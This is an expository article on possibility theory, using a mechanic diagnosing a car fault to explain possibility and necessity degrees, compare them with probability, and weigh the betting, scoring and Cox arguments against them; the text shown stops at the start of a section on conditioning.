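# Possibility theory as an alternative to probability for representing and updating uncertainty

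## What is a degree of possibility, and how does it differ from a probability?

Possibility theory is a mathematical theory of uncertainty for cases where information is incomplete. Like probability theory, it attaches numbers between 0 and 1 to claims, but it takes maximums where probability adds. It also gives each claim two numbers instead of one. The degree of possibility measures how compatible the claim is with the available information, and the degree of necessity measures how certain that information makes it. The theory grew out of work by the economist G. L. S. Shackle and by Lotfi Zadeh, the inventor of fuzzy sets. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, two computer scientists in Toulouse, have developed much of it since. Their *Possibility Theory and Its Applications* lists uses in database querying, scheduling, risk analysis and machine learning.

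### States and their degrees

A state is a description of how things might stand. The states on a list exclude one another, so only one of them can be the actual one. Take a car that will not start, and a mechanic who is considering a dead battery, a faulty starter motor and a fuel problem. (She assumes, to keep things simple, that exactly one of these is to blame.)

A possibility distribution, written π, gives each state a degree. Degree 0 means that the mechanic rules the state out. Degree 1 means that nothing she knows speaks against it. Degrees in between mark states that would surprise her more or less. Suppose she settles on

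π(battery) = 1, π(starter) = 0.6, π(fuel) = 0.3.

The only constraint is that at least one state must have degree 1. If the list is complete, one of the states is the actual one, so information that counted against all of them would be inconsistent. Several states, or even all of them, may have degree 1, and the degrees need not sum to a fixed total (here they sum to 1.9).

A possibility of 1 means only that the mechanic has no reason to doubt the battery explanation. On its own, it doesn't make that explanation likely, whereas a probability of 1 would make it certain.

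### From states to claims

Most questions concern claims that cover several states, such as "the cause is the starter or the fuel". The possibility of a claim, written Π, is the highest degree among the states in which it holds, because a claim is as possible as the most possible way for it to be true. For "starter or fuel", the most possible state is the starter, so Π(starter or fuel) = 0.6. The fuel problem is less possible, so including it makes the claim no more compatible with what the mechanic knows.

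The rule for "or" follows at once. The highest degree in two pooled sets of states is the larger of the two separate highest degrees:

Π(A or B) = max(Π(A), Π(B)).

The necessity of a claim A is N(A) = 1 − Π(not A), so a claim is certain to the extent that its opposite is hard to believe. The negation of "battery" is "starter or fuel", which has possibility 0.6, so N(battery) = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Only the most possible alternative affects this value, so the mechanic could set the possibility of a fuel problem anywhere between 0 and 0.6 and N(battery) would still be 0.4.

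The rule for "and" takes one more step. "A and B" fails exactly when A fails or B fails, so N(A and B) = 1 − max(Π(not A), Π(not B)), which is the same as

N(A and B) = min(N(A), N(B)).

In the car example, "battery or starter" has necessity 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and "battery or fuel" has necessity 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Both claims are true only if the cause is the battery, and N(battery) is the smaller of the two necessities, 0.4.

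The other two combinations yield only inequalities. N(A or B) can exceed both N(A) and N(B). For example, the battery has necessity 0.4 and the starter 0, yet "battery or starter" has 0.7. This makes sense because a mechanic can be fairly sure that a fault is electrical without being sure which part has failed. Π(A and B) can fall below both Π(A) and Π(B). The starter is possible to degree 0.6 and the fuel to degree 0.3, but the two together are impossible on this list. The AI researcher Peter Cheeseman, who defended probability as the only sound calculus, mistakenly cited Π(A and B) = min(Π(A), Π(B)) as a rule of the theory. Dubois and Prade (2013), in *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories*, a paper from 1988, replied that the equality holds only in special cases, chiefly for claims about variables that do not interact.

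Since some state always has degree 1, and that state belongs either to A or to its negation, at least one of Π(A) and Π(not A) is 1. Hence any claim with positive necessity has possibility 1. The two numbers therefore can't vary independently, because for any claim either N is 0 or Π is 1. *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models* (2026), a statistics paper, calls the set of states at degree 1 the "core", and a claim that leaves out any part of the core has necessity 0. If the mechanic found no reason to doubt the starter as an explanation either, and raised its degree to 1, N(battery) would drop from 0.4 to 0, while N(battery or starter) would stay at 0.7.

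Two statements are enough to generate the whole distribution. Suppose the mechanic says only that she is certain to degree 0.4 that the battery is at fault. Dubois and Prade's principle of minimal specificity gives each state the highest possibility her statement allows, so the battery gets 1 and the other two states get 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. She then adds that she is certain to degree 0.7 that the fault is electrical, which caps the fuel problem at 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Taking the lower cap for each state gives 1, 0.6 and 0.3 again.

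### The same car in probabilities

A second mechanic instead assigns probabilities of 0.6 to the battery, 0.3 to the starter and 0.1 to the fuel. The table shows both descriptions.

| Claim | Possibility Π | Necessity N | Probability P |
|---|---|---|---|
| battery | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| starter | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| fuel | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| battery or starter | 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| battery or fuel | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
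| starter or fuel | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

In the last column the entries for a claim and its negation always sum to 1: once the battery has 0.6, "starter or fuel" must have 0.4. Doubt about one explanation automatically becomes support for the others. In the possibility columns it does not. The starter has possibility 0.6 and necessity 0, which means that the mechanic half expects it to be innocent and has nothing that positively points to it. (Each probability in the table lies between N and Π. The definitions do not force this, but one reading of the degrees, as bounds on an unknown probability, requires it.)

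The possibilities should not be turned into probabilities by dividing each by their sum, 1.9, because that treats the absence of an objection to a state as evidence for it. The battery would get about 0.53, the starter 0.32 and the fuel 0.16, and each share would shrink if the mechanic had failed to rule out more states.

The maximum also ignores how many ways a claim can be true. If the mechanic gives ten obscure fuel faults a possibility of 0.3 each, the possibility that one of them is the cause is still 0.3, whereas ten faults with a probability of 0.05 each would together have a probability of 0.5. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025), a review of statistical uses, summarizes the mathematical difference as "optimization is to possibility theory what integration is to probability theory". Adding is better for a garage with records of how often each fault turns up, because ten rare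 faults can be common when taken together. It would be misleading if the mechanic had merely thought of ten ways to describe a fuel problem.

### How to write down total ignorance

Now suppose the mechanic knows nothing about the car. She assigns every state possibility 1, so every contingent claim (one that logic alone does not settle) has possibility 1 and necessity 0. "Battery" and "not the battery" both get the pair (1, 0).

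The traditional probabilistic answer is the principle of indifference: with no reason to prefer any state, give them all the same probability, here 1/3. But the result depends on how finely she divides the states. If she splits "fuel" into an empty tank, a clogged filter and a dead pump, there are five states with probability 1/5 each. The probability of a fuel problem rises from 1/3 to 3/5 and that of a battery problem falls from 1/3 to 1/5, though she has learned nothing about the car. She could avoid this by keeping 1/3 for fuel and giving its three parts 1/9 each, but then she would no longer be indifferent among the five states. In possibility theory, each new state gets a possibility of 1 and the existing values don't change.

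In *Ignorance and Indifference*, the philosopher John Norton (2008) discusses John Maynard Keynes's version of this old puzzle, in which a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. If the three are treated as equally likely, the probability that he comes from France is 1/3. Merging Ireland and Great Britain into "British Isles" raises it to 1/2.

Norton thinks it far-fetched to defend indifference by saying that one partition is right and the skill lies in finding it, and gives a case in which this defence cannot work. A glass holds water and wine, and the ratio of water to wine lies between 1/2 and 2, so the ratio of wine to water does too. If probability is spread evenly over the ratio of water to wine, the chance of at least as much water as wine is 2/3. If it is spread evenly over the ratio of wine to water, the same chance is 1/3. The two descriptions mirror each other exactly,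 so nothing in either could justify preferring it. A flat possibility distribution avoids the clash because every value keeps degree 1 when the variable is re-expressed. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) makes a similar case for neural networks. It notes that a probability density changes when the variable does, and argues that when information is limited, a rule that forces all the mass onto the hypotheses represents ignorance poorly.

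Dubois and Prade (1994), in *Non-standard theories of uncertainty in knowledge representation and reasoning*, show that when three states are possible, no assignment of positive probabilities gives the same probability to every claim whose truth is unknown. In the car example, equal probabilities would require P(battery) = P(battery or starter), so P(starter) = 0. By the same argument, the other two states also have probability 0, so the probabilities don't sum to 1.

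Norton concludes that ignorance is a definite state of belief that gives every contingent claim the same value, and that the paradoxes appear only when people insist that it be a probability distribution. He does not derive possibility theory from this. His ignorance value has to differ from the values of both a logical truth and a contradiction. Possibility alone does not meet this requirement, because ignorance and logical truths both have Π = 1. Necessity alone does not either, because ignorance and contradictions both have N = 0. The pair (Π, N) does, since ignorance gets (1, 0), logical truths (1, 1) and contradictions (0, 0).

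Dubois and Prade's other argument compares someone who knows nothing about a coin with someone who has flipped it a million times and seen as many heads as tails. Both will give heads a probability of 1/2 and be equally unsure of the next flip, but the second person has nearly all the evidence there could be. Dubois and Prade plot the two states of knowledge in a triangle, with support for a claim on one axis and support for its negation on the other. The unknown coin is at the corner (0, 0) and the well-tested coin is at (0.5, 0.5). Probabilities always lie on the sloping side, where the two supports sum to 1.

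The same picture shows a limit of possibility theory. A claim and its negation cannot both have positive necessity, so a possibility distribution always lies on one of the two axes and can never reach (0.5, 0.5). A possibility distribution for the well-tested coin must therefore put heads and tails both at 1, the same as for the unknown coin. So a single possibility distribution cannot tell ignorance from known randomness any better than a single probability distribution can, though it does give a stable way to represent ignorance. Placing both coins requires a richer theory, such as Glenn Shafer's theory of evidence, which spreads weights over sets of states and covers the whole triangle.

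Probabilists can reply by putting a probability distribution over each coin's unknown bias, narrow for the tested coin and broad for the other. This separates the two cases, but Dubois and Prade object that it complicates the model and that people may be unable to put numbers on their uncertainty about a probability. The wine and water example adds another difficulty, because whoever draws the broad distribution has to choose a scale on which it is flat.

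A drawback of representing ignorance this way is that, with N = 0 for every contingent claim, the mechanic has no basis for choosing which part to check first. Dubois and Prade concede that the uniform probability distribution may be more useful in decision-support systems, and they limit their argument to the representation of knowledge.

### Ordinal and numerical scales

Whether degrees of possibility are ordinary numbers depends on the scale. *Practical Methods for Constructing Possibility Distributions* (Dubois and Prade, 2015) distinguishes five kinds of scale, from a simple ranking of states to numbers. The main divide is between ordinal and numerical scales.

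On an ordinal scale only the order of the levels matters. The mechanic could replace 1, 0.6 and 0.3 with 1, 0.9 and 0.2, or with "unsurprising", "odd" and "very odd", and "starter or fuel" would still have the same level as the starter. Maximum and minimum are legitimate operations because they always return one of the existing levels, but sums, averages and products are not, and it means nothing to call the starter twice as possible as the fuel. Necessity requires only a way to reverse the order of the levels. However, comparing a possibility with a necessity can give different results under different labels. Under the original numbers, N(battery) = 0.4 is larger than Π(fuel) = 0.3, but under the new ones N(battery) = 0.1 is smaller than Π(fuel) = 0.2. The ranking of the states is the same in both cases, so the comparison is meaningless unless the mechanic has also fixed which level mirrors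 which.

On a numerical scale, the ratios between degrees have meaning, so the degrees can be multiplied. Suppose the possibility that one car has a faulty starter is 0.6, and the possibility that an unrelated car has a fuel problem is 0.3. On an ordinal scale, the possibility of both is the minimum, 0.3. It would also be 0.3 if the first car had a dead battery, at degree 1, because the minimum depends only on the lowest degree. The product is 0.18 with the faulty starter and 0.3 with the dead battery. But multiplying requires someone to defend the claim that a degree of 0.6 is twice a degree of 0.3, and an expert who can easily rank three causes may have no idea whether one is twice as possible as another. An intermediate scale uses only the powers of some fixed number, and is equivalent to the whole-number "ranks" of disbelief that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced. The choice of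 scale also determines how the degrees are revised when evidence arrives.

### Shackle, Zadeh, and Dubois and Prade

Between 1940 and 1970, Shackle developed a graded notion of possibility on a reversed scale, based on how surprised a person would be if an outcome occurred. Zero "potential surprise" meant that nothing stood in the way of the outcome, and some maximum value meant complete astonishment. The potential surprise of an event was that of the least surprising way it could happen, so the maximum rule for possibility became a minimum rule for surprise. With a maximum of 1, the mechanic's potential surprise at a fuel problem is 0.7.

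Shackle proposed potential surprise because probability requires a complete list of outcomes, which is hard to make. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, argues that the theory still matters to risk analysis. Business decisions create outcomes that nobody had thought of, so a complete list needs an entry for "something else", and no one knows how much probability to reserve for it. Potential surprise requires no such reserve because, according to Derbyshire, disbelief in one possibility has no bearing on disbelief in another.

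Adding a new state leaves the existing degrees of possibility unchanged, but it can lower certainty. If the mechanic adds "some other cause" at 0.5, her three original degrees remain the same and N(battery) stays at 0.4. If she adds it at 0.8, N(battery) falls to 0.2. If she considers an unknown cause fully possible and adds it at 1, N(battery) falls to 0, so she is not certain to any degree that the battery is the cause.

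Two philosophers developed related ideas independently of Zadeh. In 1973, David Lewis ranked possible worlds by their similarity to a given world to analyse sentences such as "If I were rich, I would buy a big boat". L. J. Cohen, writing about legal proof, proposed degrees of provability that behave exactly like degrees of necessity. If a hypothesis is provable to any degree, its negation is not provable at all.

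The name and much of the later research go back to Zadeh (1978), *Fuzzy Sets as a Basis for a Theory of Possibility*. Zadeh was interested in the meaning of vague statements. His best-known example is the number of eggs Hans eats for breakfast. Hans can easily eat up to four, so those numbers have possibility 1, and the degrees then fall from 0.8 for five eggs to 0.2 for eight. The probabilities of what he actually eats are 0.1 for one egg, 0.8 for two and 0.1 for three, so three eggs are fully possible but rather improbable. The degrees here measure ease, not Shackle's surprise or what the mechanic means. Zadeh paired them with the maximum rule but did not yet have the full theory. According to Dubois and Prade, in *40 Years of Research in Possibilistic Logic*, that came with their own 1988 book, which paired possibility with necessity.

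### Possibility is not a degree of truth

People often confuse degrees of possibility with the degrees of truth in fuzzy logic because Zadeh uses the same numbers for both. In his account, the statement "John is young" fits an age of 28 to degree 0.7. This degree describes the meaning of "young", so it would be the same even if everybody knew John's age. For someone who has heard only that John is young, 0.7 is also the possibility that John is 28. Here it describes that person's information about John's age.

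The mechanic's battery shows how a degree of possibility differs from a degree of truth. If a voltmeter shows that the battery holds half its charge, "the battery is charged" may be true to degree 0.5, with no uncertainty left. If instead the battery is either fully charged or flat and she cannot tell which, the claim is either true or false, and a possibility of 0.5 for "charged", with 1 for "flat", measures her doubt.

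The two kinds of degree also obey different rules. The degree of truth of a compound statement usually depends only on the degrees of its parts. If a battery is charged to degree 0.5 and new to degree 0.8, fuzzy logic can make "charged and new" true to degree 0.5. According to *Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics*, degrees of belief cannot work like that, and a calculus that forces them to will at worst be left with only the values true and false. For the mechanic who knows nothing, for example, "the battery is flat" and "the battery is not flat" both have possibility 1. If the possibility of a conjunction were always the minimum of the possibilities of its parts, a battery that is both flat and not flat would be fully possible too.

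## What do the degrees mean, and can it be rational to hold them?

The mechanic's 0.6 for the starter describes her information, but a colleague can't tell from the number alone whether it makes sense to multiply it by another degree, base a bet on it, or check it against the garage's records. That depends on what she means by it, and researchers mean at least four different things by such numbers.

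| Reading | What 0.6 for the starter means | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| ranking | the starter is less plausible than the battery and more plausible than the fuel | ordinal |
| bound on a probability | the chance that the cause is the starter, or something with a lower degree, is at most 0.6 | numerical, with products |
| relative likelihood | what she observed was 0.6 times as probable with a bad starter as with a dead battery | numerical, with products |
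| order of magnitude | a bad starter is a step rarer than a dead battery | whole-number steps, or a bare order |

An old and serious objection is that nobody should hold such degrees under any reading, because rational degrees of belief have to be probabilities. The three best-known arguments for that conclusion rest on different premises, and the readings differ in how well they can answer them.

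### A ranking of states

On the weakest reading, the degrees only put the states in order. One claim ranks at least as high as another if its highest-ranked state ranks at least as high as the other's. Dubois and Prade point out that Adam Grove and Peter Gärdenfors used such orders to model how beliefs change. The mechanic accepts a claim when it ranks strictly above its negation, which is the equivalent of positive necessity without numbers. She accepts "battery" because it ranks above both alternatives.

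These orders behave differently from orders of probability. The starter ranks above the fuel, but "battery or starter" ties with "battery or fuel", because the battery is the highest-ranked state in each. No probability distribution can reproduce this pattern, because if P(starter) is larger than P(fuel), it stays larger after P(battery) is added to both. So relabelling the numbers does not, in general, turn a possibility ranking into a probability ranking.

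With only an order, the mechanic can rank a state last but can't mark it as impossible. The mechanic needs a list of levels with a zero at the bottom to do that.

### A bound on a probability

Statisticians mostly read Π as a ceiling on a probability and N as a floor, so that N(A) ≤ P(A) ≤ Π(A) for every claim A. The credal set is the set of all probability distributions that respect these bounds. In the car example two conditions generate it: P(fuel) ≤ 0.3 and P(starter or fuel) ≤ 0.6. The second mechanic's distribution of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 belongs to the set, since it gives these claims 0.1 and 0.4. The whole set is a four-sided region with these corners:

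| Corner | Battery | Starter | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Every bound is reached at one or more corners. The probability of "starter" reaches its upper bound of 0.6 at corner 2, and that of "battery or starter" reaches its lower bound of 0.7 at corners 3 and 4.

*Valid and efficient possibilistic structure learning in Gaussian linear regression* (Martin, Singer and Williams, 2025) gives a compact way to interpret a single degree. Under every distribution in the credal set, the probability that the true state has a degree of α or less is at most α. So the 0.3 for the fuel means that there is at most a 30% chance that the true state has a degree of 0.3 or less. For someone who knows nothing and gives every state a degree of 1, the credal set contains all distributions, including those that put nearly all the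 probability on one state.

On this reading, a higher degree does not mean a higher probability. At corner 3, the starter has probability 0 and the fuel 0.3, although the starter has the higher degree. This reading therefore does not preserve the mechanic's ranking of the two parts, which was all the ordinal reading expressed.

Possibility distributions can describe only some credal sets. Suppose a colleague looks at the same car and assigns possibility 0.5 to the battery, 1 to the starter and 0.3 to the fuel. His bounds are compatible with the mechanic's, and together they put the battery's probability between 0.4 and 0.5 and the starter's between 0.5 and 0.6. Both explanations would then have positive necessity, which no possibility distribution allows for rival explanations. In *A Geometric and Game-Theoretic Study of the Conjunction of Possibility Measures*, Miranda, Troffaes and Destercke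 (2014) work out when the minimum of two possibility measures is still a possibility measure, and how to adjust the two when it isn't.

If a garage has records that nobody has counted, there is a correct probability between the bounds. Peter Walley, a statistician who developed a general theory of such bounds, doubts that there is one for this particular car. Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, argues that in most problems the supposed underlying probability has no useful meaning, and that the two bounds are better understood as limits on the prices at which a person will bet. In both interpretations the degrees are real numbers, and Dubois and Prade associate reading them as bounds with the product-based version of the theory.

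### A likelihood without a prior

Suppose the car clicks when the driver turns the key. This happens in 50% of cars with a dead battery, 30% of those with a bad starter, and 15% of those with a fuel problem. These figures are likelihoods, which give the probability of the clicking under each explanation, not the probability of the explanation itself. Dividing each by the largest gives the mechanic's degrees of 1, 0.6 and 0.3.

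This reading also gives a reason for the maximum rule. The chance of clicking given "starter or fuel" is an average of 30% and 15%, weighted by how common the two faults are. A mechanic who doesn't know how common they are can still say that the average is at most 30%, the larger of the two. The numerical scale matters on this reading too, because clicking is twice as probable with a bad starter as with a fuel problem, and likelihoods from independent clues multiply.

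The relative likelihood does not give upper bounds on the probabilities of the causes, though its values look like such bounds. Suppose 80% of the cars that come to this garage with the complaint have fuel problems, and battery and starter faults account for 10% each. Multiplying these rates by the likelihoods of the click (0.5 for the battery, 0.3 for the starter and 0.15 for the fuel) gives 0.05, 0.03 and 0.12. After hearing the click, the mechanic should give a fuel problem a probability of 0.12/0.20 = 0.6, which is twice its relative likelihood of 0.3. Martin and colleagues therefore use the relative likelihood only to rank the candidates, and take a further step to turn the ranking into degrees with a frequency guarantee.

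### An order of magnitude

In Spohn's ranking of disbelief, rank 0 means no disbelief, and rank k can stand for a probability of about εᵏ, where ε is a small number. With ε = 0.1, a claim of rank 7 has a probability of about one in ten million.

The maximum rule arises because adding probabilities of different orders of magnitude barely changes the larger one. With ε = 0.01, let the starter have rank 1 and the fuel rank 2. Their probabilities are about 0.01 and 0.0001, and the sum, 0.0101, is still of order 0.01. So "starter or fuel" has rank 1, the smaller of the two ranks, which corresponds to the larger degree of possibility. Adding ranks amounts to multiplying degrees. The mechanic's degrees do not fit this scale, because 0.6 and 0.3 are not both whole-number powers of any single number. She would have to say "one step" and "two steps" instead.

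The approximation fails when there are many states. With ε = 0.1, ten separate faults of rank 2 have a total probability of about 0.1, which is rank 1.

"Big-stepped" probabilities are a related idea that needs no tiny numbers. A distribution is big-stepped if, when its states are listed from most to least probable, each state is more probable than all those after it put together. The second mechanic's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 qualify, since 0.6 exceeds 0.4 and 0.3 exceeds 0.1. To find the more probable of two claims that exclude each other, she only has to compare their best states. Her probabilities and the bare ranking therefore always agree on such questions, and an ordinal scale is enough. But this condition is strict. With twenty possible faults, the rarest must have a probability below one in 500,000. In a garage where three faults are about equally common, the distribution cannot be big-stepped,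 because the most common of the three is less probable than the other two together.

### The betting argument

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti tied degrees of belief to bets. On his account, a person's degree of belief in a claim is the price at which she would be willing either to buy or to sell a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. She is incoherent if a bookmaker can offer her a set of trades, each of which she accepts, that together lose her money however things turn out (a "Dutch book").

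The prices of mutually exclusive claims that cover every case must therefore sum to 1. If they sum to more, the bookmaker profits by selling her all the tickets, since exactly one pays out. If they sum to less, he profits by buying them all from her.

The mechanic is certain to lose money if she treats either her possibility degrees or her necessity degrees as such prices. At the possibility degrees, she would pay 1 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.9 for three tickets that together return 1. At the necessity degrees, she would sell the same tickets for 0.4 + 0 + 0 = 0.4 and have to pay out 1. The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to keep the degrees has to reject a premise.

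The betting argument for probability assumes that a person will buy and sell a bet at the same price. Walley calls this assumption the "dogma of precision" and finds none of the arguments for it compelling. If you know only that an urn contains coloured balls, you might buy a bet on red at a very low price and sell one at a very high price, but the two prices have no reason to meet. In Walley's theory a person has a highest buying price and a lowest selling price, and between the two she may do either or neither. Robin Giles had proposed this kind of reading for possibility degrees in 1982. Miranda and de Cooman's *Epistemic independence in numerical possibility theory* likewise treats the degrees as upper betting rates and requires them to meet the usual standards for such rates.

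If the mechanic buys a ticket on A for at most N(A) and sells one for at least Π(A), no bookmaker can make her lose for certain. Under the second mechanic's probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a ticket on A is worth P(A) on average. She never pays more than N(A), which is at most P(A), and never accepts less than Π(A), which is at least P(A). None of her trades therefore has a negative average value, and neither does any package of them, whereas a package that lost money in every state would. She can still lose in some states. If she buys a battery ticket for 0.4 and sells a starter ticket for 0.6 and a fuel ticket for 0.3, she is 0.5 ahead before the fault is known. She ends up 1.5 ahead if the battery is dead and loses 0.5 otherwise.

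The proof needs only one probability distribution between the bounds. The rule that some state must have degree 1 guarantees that there is one, because putting all the probability on that state gives such a distribution. The rule therefore protects her from a sure loss.

Walley's coherence condition requires more than avoiding sure loss. If she charged 0.8 for a ticket on "starter" and 0.6 for one on "starter or fuel", no one could guarantee a profit at her expense, but the 0.8 would be pointless because the cheaper ticket pays whenever the more expensive one does. Her actual prices avoid this problem because each is the highest probability that the credal set allows for its event, reached at one of the set's corners.

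One can derive the maximum rule from prices. Suppose she has set only two selling prices, 0.3 for "fuel" and 0.6 for the wider claim "starter or fuel". Walley's "natural extension" procedure works out what these prices imply for all other tickets. It gives 0.6 for the starter and 1 for the battery, as the maximum rule does. *Supremum preserving upper probabilities* (De Cooman and Aeyels, 1999) shows that the two methods agree in general when the original claims are nested one inside the next, given some continuity conditions. The agreement covers only tickets that pay a fixed amount. When payoffs vary, calculating the price involves a sum again. If a ticket pays 10 for a bad starter and 20 for a fuel problem, the selling price is the highest average payoff in the credal set, which is 10 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.3 = 9, at corner 4.

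No bookmaker can guarantee a profit against the mechanic, but her prices are lopsided. For every claim, either N is 0 or Π is 1, so she will either pay nothing for a ticket or sell it only for its full payout. If the owner of a coin that has landed heads half the time in a million flips gives heads and tails a possibility of 1 each, he will pay nothing for a ticket on heads, even though he knows it is worth half its payout. His prices are coherent, but they leave out almost everything he knows about the coin. The general theory of lower and upper prices, which shows that the mechanic's prices are coherent, treats possibility measures as a narrow special case. Walley concludes that they suit special kinds of problems and that only the general theory can model the most common types of uncertainty.

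Coherence also doesn't make the prices good. Suppose she gets her degrees from the likelihoods of the clicking noise and sells fuel tickets at 0.3 in the garage where the chance is really 0.6. She loses 0.3 per ticket on average, though she is never certain to lose on any one car. She needs frequencies to guard against that kind of loss.

Dubois, Prade and Smets (2001) offer a different way out in *New Semantics for Quantitative Possibility Theory*. They accept that a person who has to bet will use one rate for both sides, but deny that the rate reveals what she believes. Equal rates on every outcome might come from someone who knows the process is random or from someone who knows nothing about it. In their account she holds weights on sets of states, as in Shafer's theory, and splits each weight equally among the members of its set only when she has to bet. The mechanic's degrees correspond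 to a weight of 0.4 on the battery alone, 0.3 on "battery or starter" and 0.3 on all three states. Her betting rates are therefore 0.65, 0.25 and 0.1, which sum to 1, so no bookmaker can guarantee a profit against her.

Many sets of weights lead to the same betting rates. Dubois and colleagues choose the set that presupposes the least belief, and prove that it always corresponds to a possibility distribution. Splitting the weights equally is the principle of indifference again, and it still depends on how one divides the states. But it now affects only the bets, not the underlying beliefs.

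### Lindley's scoring argument

De Finetti's second argument does not involve betting. A person receives a penalty for each number she assigns to a claim, equal to the squared distance between that number and 1 if the claim is true, or 0 if it is false. Her numbers are defective if another set of numbers would have received a lower total penalty in every state. He showed that this leads to the same notion of coherence as the betting argument, and Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane extend the equivalence from squared distance to a large family of penalties.

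Dennis Lindley, a British statistician, gave the most ambitious version in 1982. He did not want the result to depend on a particular penalty. Molinari (2023), in *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability*, sets out his assumptions:

- A belief in a claim is a single number. The penalty depends only on that number and on whether the claim is true, and the total penalty is the sum over claims.
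- No other set of numbers does at least as well in every state and better in some.
- There is one best number for a claim that is certainly true and a different one for a claim that is certainly false.
- The penalties vary smoothly.

The conclusion is correspondingly weaker than de Finetti's. The numbers need not be probabilities, but a formula that depends only on the penalty must convert them into probabilities. For example, if the penalty for reporting x is (1 − x)⁴ when the claim is true and x⁴ when it is false, a person whose probability for the claim is 0.6 does best to report about 0.53.

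Possibility degrees fail the test. With squared distance, the mechanic's 1 for "battery" and 0.6 for "not the battery" give her a penalty of 0.36 if the battery is dead and 1.16 if it isn't. Reporting 0.7 and 0.3 would have given penalties of 0.18 and 0.98, lower in both cases. Changing the penalty doesn't help, because the formula has to turn equal numbers into equal probabilities, and "battery" has the same possibility, 1, as a logical truth. The battery would then need a probability of 1, leaving 0 for the starter and the fuel. Lindley concluded that possibility measures were inadmissible, together with belief functions and several other rivals to probability. *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* (Lindley, 1987) challenged the rivals' supporters to produce anything that probability could not do better, and Lindley (1990) wrote of "the inevitability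 of probability".

Goodman, Nguyen and Rogers (1991), in *On the Scoring Approach to Admissibility of Uncertainty Measures in Expert Systems*, recast Lindley's argument as a formal game and found its conclusion too strong. They show that the maximum rule is the limit of rules that pass Lindley's test. One of the families of rules they list illustrates this. Raising the starter's 0.6 and the fuel's 0.3 to the tenth power gives about 0.006 and 0.000006. This leaves 0.994 for the battery, and the tenth root of 0.994 is 0.9994. The degrees 0.9994, 0.6 and 0.3 are admissible under a suitable penalty because their tenth powers are probabilities. The rule for combining two of them is to add their tenth powers and take the tenth root. For "starter or fuel" this gives 0.60006, where the maximum gives 0.6, and higher powers bring the two still closer.

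The hidden probabilities in this construction are very small and differ by orders of magnitude, so it amounts to Spohn's reading. It answers Lindley's argument if the degrees are shorthand for such probabilities, but not for someone who takes 0.6 to mean that a bad starter is a serious rival to the battery, because the admissible belief near hers gives the starter a probability of 0.6%.

Goodman and colleagues also show that the result depends on adding up the penalties. Under some other ways of combining them, there are admissible measures that no formula turns into a probability. But adding is a natural choice, so a defender of possibility theory does better to question the first assumption, that a belief is one number. The mechanic gives the battery the pair (1, 0.4) and a logical truth the pair (1, 1), and the step that forced the battery's probability up to 1 ignored the second number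 in each pair. This reply still needs a penalty for pairs. Until someone supplies a good one, it shows only that the original test doesn't apply to her beliefs, not that they would pass a similar test designed for pairs.

### Cox's theorem

The physicist Richard Cox used neither bets nor penalties. In 1946 he set out to show that any sensible calculus of plausibility is probability on a possibly different scale. His assumptions are roughly these. The plausibility of a claim, given some information, is a real number. The plausibility of "A and B" depends only on that of A and that of B given A. And the plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A. Together with consistency and some smoothness, these lead to the product and sum rules. (Cox's own proof had gaps. Joseph Halpern found a counterexample for finite sets of states, and others have closed the gaps with extra assumptions.)

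Horvitz, Heckerman and Langlotz (1986), in *A Framework for Comparing Alternative Formalisms for Plausible Reasoning*, brought the theorem into artificial intelligence to identify exactly where rival methods differ from probability. Possibility theory differs on negation, because Π(A) does not determine Π(not A). "Battery" and "battery or starter" both have possibility 1, but their negations have possibilities 0.6 and 0.3. The necessity of a proposition does not determine the necessity of its negation either. "Starter" and "fuel" both have necessity 0, but their negations have necessities 0.4 and 0.7.

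The assumption about "A and B" causes much less trouble. In the product-based version, the possibility of "A and B" is the possibility of A times that of B given A, just as with probabilities. Only the sum rule, which comes from the assumption about negation, is missing.

If plausibility is a single quantity, it is hard to see what the plausibility of "not A" could depend on other than the plausibility of A. But the mechanic's pair for "not A" also depends only on the pair for A. If A has the pair (Π, N), then "not A" has (1 − N, 1 − Π). So the disagreement is less about negation than about Cox's first assumption, that one number is enough to describe a state of belief. Neither Cox nor Lindley argued for that assumption. One reason to doubt it is that an untried coin and a coin flipped a million times can have the same probability of heads, though a possibility distribution cannot distinguish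 them either.

### The ordinal reading gets no help from prices

All of these replies use numbers. The betting reply needs amounts of money between N(A) and Π(A), so it supports the numerical scale. A mechanic who has only ranked the three causes has no prices at which a bookmaker could trade with her, and no numbers for Lindley to score or Cox to rescale. Neither the arguments for probability nor the replies to them apply to her. Dubois and colleagues fairly describe the purely ordinal theory as a way to avoid the problem of measuring belief, but avoiding that problem doesn't show that her attitude is reasonable.

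The support has to come from choices instead. Leonard Savage derived probabilities from axioms about a person's preferences between actions, and Dubois and Prade report that similar axioms justify the ordinal theory, though they can't be the same as Savage's. Suppose the mechanic thinks faulty wiring is as plausible as a dead battery, with the starter below both and the fuel last. Someone offers her a choice between two free tickets, one on "battery or starter" and the other on "battery or fuel". Both claims contain a top-ranked state, and so do their negations, so the claims have the same possibility and the same necessity, and she is indifferent between the tickets. But the tickets differ only in that the first pays for a bad starter and the second for a fuel problem, and she thinks the starter is more plausible. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, she should ignore the states in which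 the tickets pay the same and take the first one. The first ticket is also the better choice under every probability distribution that makes the starter more probable than the fuel.

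## How does a degree change when evidence arrives?

The mechanic tests the battery with a meter and finds that it works. The battery's degree drops to 0, leaving 0.6 for the starter and 0.3 for the fuel. These degrees no longer form a possibility distribution because no state has degree 1, so she has to revise them. Researchers call this step conditioning.

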